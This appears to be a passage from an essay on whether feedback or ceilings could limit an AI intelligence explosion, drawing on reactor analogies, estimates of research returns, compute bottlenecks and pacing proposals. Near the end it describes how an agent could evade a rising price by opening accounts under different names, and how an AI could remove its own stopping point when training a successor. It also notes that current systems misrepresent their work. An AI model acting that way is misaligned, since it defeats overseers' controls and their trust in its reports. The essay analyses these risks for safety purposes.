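Feedback also has to grow with the thing it limits, as air resistance increases when a car speeds up. A finite fuel supply is only a fixed limit, because the car can go at full speed until the fuel runs out.

| Candidate | Type | Opposes growth throughout | Acts before harm | System cannot remove it | Small trials can measure it |
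|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and chip supply | Ceiling | No | Not reliably | Mostly | Partly |
| Heat in chips | Feedback on temperature | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Diminishing returns to research | Feedback | Yes, but perhaps too weakly | Unknown | Yes | Poorly |
| Computing power for experiments | Feedback, if nothing can replace it | Disputed | Unknown | Partly | Partly |
| Real-world experiments | Delay | In some fields | Sometimes | Partly | Yes |
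| Fixed budget | Ceiling | No | If small enough | If others enforce it | Yes |
| Price that rises with use | Feedback | Yes | If steep enough | If others enforce it | Yes |
| Training to stop at "good enough" | Feedback on effort | Near the target | Depends on the target | No | Partly |

### Power, heat and chips

The electricity needed to train notable AI models doubles roughly every year, according to Stanford's 2025 AI Index (reported in Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months*, 2026). After ten more doublings, a 1-gigawatt site would need about 1,000 gigawatts, roughly twice what the United States uses now. This growth has to stop somewhere, but until the electricity supply runs out, using more power does not make an AI system slow down.

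Heat looks more like the reactor case, because a processor lowers its clock speed when it gets too hot. But a better model may do the same job with fewer operations and so produce less heat. The temperature feedback would then weaken as capability grew.

Chip supply is harder to get around, since factories take years to build. It limits growth that depends on more hardware, but software can improve without more chips.

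### When AI improves AI

The debate about AI that improves AI centers on the returns to research effort, or r. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, define r as the number for which doubling the research input multiplies software efficiency by 2^r.

Suppose that AI systems do all the research. Doubling the efficiency of their software lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when research input doubles. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

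In the usual model, r = λ/β, where λ describes how much extra researchers speed up progress and β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give an example above the threshold in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They averaged Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI and got λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. They assumed that the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

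That example ignores the computing power, or compute, that researchers need for experiments. Ho and Whitfill suggest that if compute stays fixed, extra researchers might have only a third of the effect. That lowers λ to about 0.47 and r to 0.46, and each doubling then takes 46 percent longer than the last.

| Doubling of software efficiency | Time needed if r = 1.39 | Time needed if r = 0.46 |
|---|---|---|
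| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 6.6 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 9.6 months |
| Ninth | 2 weeks | 7.6 years |
| All nine (a 512-fold gain) | 17 months | 23 years |

A small departure from 1 in either r or k can change the outcome completely. A reactor's power doubles about every 347 generations at k = 1.002 and halves about as often at k = 0.998.

The thresholds k = 1 and r = 1 are not equivalent. At k = 1 a reactor's power is steady, but at r = 1 software keeps doubling at regular intervals, like the power of a reactor held at a constant k above 1. An r above 1 is more like a reactor whose k rises with its power, as Chernobyl's did. Negative feedback can bring k below 1 and make power fall, whereas an r below 1 only makes each software doubling take longer than the last. Algorithms already discovered remain available, so diminishing returns cannot shut anything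 down.

Taken literally, the faster example also fits infinitely many doublings into 19 months. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this kind of growth is impossible unless the time each pass through the feedback loop takes rapidly approaches zero. That time is much like the neutron generation time in a reactor. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and the example needs faster progress than that from the third doubling on. Companies could shorten the loop by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far this can go.

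Returns must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits. But Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 factors of ten between the point at which AI takes over AI research and those limits. Even the low end is a millionfold gain, so the limits could easily come too late to prevent harm.

### Estimates of the returns

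The table shows estimates from Ho and Whitfill and from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which also compares earlier work. Some ranges are 90 percent intervals and others are 95 percent intervals.

| Data | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| OpenAI's staff and computing budget | 0.96 | – |
| Mainly the compute needed to reach a fixed test score | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
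| Computer vision papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language model papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

The OpenAI figure follows from four of Ho and Whitfill's inputs. On a logarithmic scale, where 0.69 is a doubling, they put yearly growth at 1.1 for software efficiency, 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff. They give compute about two-thirds of the weight in research:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

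The two highest estimates use the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. That count misses ideas from other fields, such as a technique from computer vision that many language models now use. The resulting errors could make the estimates of r too high or too low.

Tadepalli separates two conditions that the single number does not distinguish. AI has to become cheaper to run, which allows more AI researchers to run, and it has to become able to do more kinds of research task, or the remaining human work will limit progress. Tadepalli estimates the second return from the length of the tasks AI can complete, and gets 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, and the model leaves out the compute that experiments need. The model's more useful result is that running costs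 are the more likely bottleneck, with the lower return in 80 percent of simulations.

Past growth in compute may also have inflated the measured returns, because some algorithms work better with more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments in which the Transformer, the design behind most language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design at about 10¹⁵ operations and 28 times as efficient at 10¹⁷.

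Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this effect is small, given how companies probably measure progress. In Davidson's made-up example, a year of new algorithms gives a 3.3-fold gain as a company would measure it, and a 2.5-fold gain if compute stays fixed. But r depends on the logarithms of these gains:

ln 2.5 / ln 3.33 ≈ 0.76

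A correction of that size would lower the computer vision estimate from 1.26 to 0.96. Near the threshold, even a modest correction matters.

Diminishing returns are a true form of feedback, and no AI system can remove them. But most of these ranges include values both above and below 1, so they don't establish whether the overall feedback is self-limiting. No regulator would accept a reactor whose designers could not say whether its power coefficient was positive or negative.

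### Whether compute holds research back

A fixed supply of chips will stop AI progress from accelerating if every new idea needs a large experiment, but not if AI researchers can make up for scarce compute by thinking harder.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two. This elasticity is above 1 when one input can readily replace the other and near 0 when adding one is useless without adding the other. One model gave 2.58. A second, which assumed that experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, gave −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

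The same 27 yearly observations thus support opposite conclusions. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research always used a third as much compute as training, an assumption that could make the second result badly wrong.

Partial dependence on compute would cap the speed-up. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes an economic formula in which compute and labor are moderately hard to substitute. If they have equal weight, unlimited AI labor speeds up research by:

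0.5^(1/−0.2) = 2⁵ = 32

That matches the essay's figure of about 30. The drag is true feedback because it grows as AI labor increases, but a 30-fold speed-up would still fit a year of progress into 12 days.

Some people expect AI research to get around the bottleneck. Chan and colleagues list three ways this could happen: better predictions from small experiments, experiments that use less compute, and algorithms that need no experiments. They think the evidence on compute is mixed but that an explosion remains plausible. Automation is also advancing quickly. They cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026.

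Data could be another bottleneck. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found in small-scale tests that better data had made training 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, compared with 3.7 times for better models. AI systems can generate their own data in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but in biology they may have to wait for laboratory results. That delay would slow the use of AI in medicine much more than it would slow AI research, most of which happens on computers.

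Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, provided evidence from inside a company on December 4, 2026. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and accounts of it attribute this to algorithms improving faster than compute has grown.

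This weakens the case for chip supply as a limit on capability. In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN worries that it also undermines international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. A commenter notes in reply that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more compute. Kaplan's figures are less informative about experiments, since many trial runs can precede a modest final training run. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

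OpenAI's data show no sign of a slowdown. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before later training, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. Radar Digital reports that progress on measures of capability sped up less. Neither trend alone is enough to determine r, because a company can also speed up progress by adding staff and chips.

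Ho and Whitfill propose settling the matter with experiments. A laboratory could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group improves its algorithms. This would test the compute bottleneck fairly directly, but an algorithm that works in a small trial may perform differently at full scale, so the trial, like a zero-power reactor test, might lack the conditions that matter most.

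### Ceilings that people build in

A fixed budget of energy, money or actions caps what an agent can use, but doesn't restrain it before it reaches the cap. An agent with a $1,000 budget can spend the first $999 freely. Such a budget is useful if it is small and someone else controls the account, but an action that uses little of it can still do great harm.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a budget for whole companies. In their example, the share of compute that goes to research on new capabilities falls from 66 to 20 percent. With staff unchanged and Ho and Whitfill's weight for compute, research effort would fall to:

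(20/66)^0.67 ≈ 0.45

Research would proceed at less than half its former effort, but nothing in the budget would push back harder as the AI improved.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits for pretraining loss and not go below each one until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Kaplan objects that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later training that teaches models to solve problems. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either and scored 137, so a limit between its loss and theirs would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

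A ceiling can also merely postpone growth. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that companies would keep discovering algorithms they could not yet use, then advance very quickly if the ceiling were lifted or broken. They still favor the proposal because it would provide more time.

### Feedback that people build in

Designers can turn a budget into feedback by raising the price as use grows. Suppose that an agent earns $10 an hour from each server, and that the hourly price per server is 10 cents times the number of servers it uses. With n servers, its hourly profit is:

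10n − 0.1n²

Suppose a seller raises its price per server as a customer rents more, so that the customer's profit peaks at 50 servers and disappears at 100. An agent that seeks profit then has a growing reason to stop expanding. But if it can open ten accounts under different names, it can run 500 servers at the price charged for 50. The feedback therefore limits the agent only if the seller can tell which accounts belong to the same buyer.

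Training a model to stop at "good enough" puts the feedback inside the system. Suppose an agent gets its full reward for processing 95 percent of a pile of invoices and nothing extra for doing more. If it is only 99 percent sure it has reached the target, checking again might raise that to 99.9 percent. This would increase its expected reward by 0.9 percent of the full reward, so the agent may keep using computers to check its work. Deducting 1 percent of the full reward for each check would make stopping the better choice.

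Developers can test this on small jobs, but they need to check what the agent did as well as what it reported. Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes disobey instructions and misrepresent their work. An agent that stops properly with ten servers may still find new ways to pursue its target with ten thousand.

The greatest weakness is that more training can remove the stopping point. A company might do this to make its model more useful, much as the RBMK's engineers removed absorbers to get more energy from the fuel. An AI system that helps train its successor could also remove the stopping point or leave it out.
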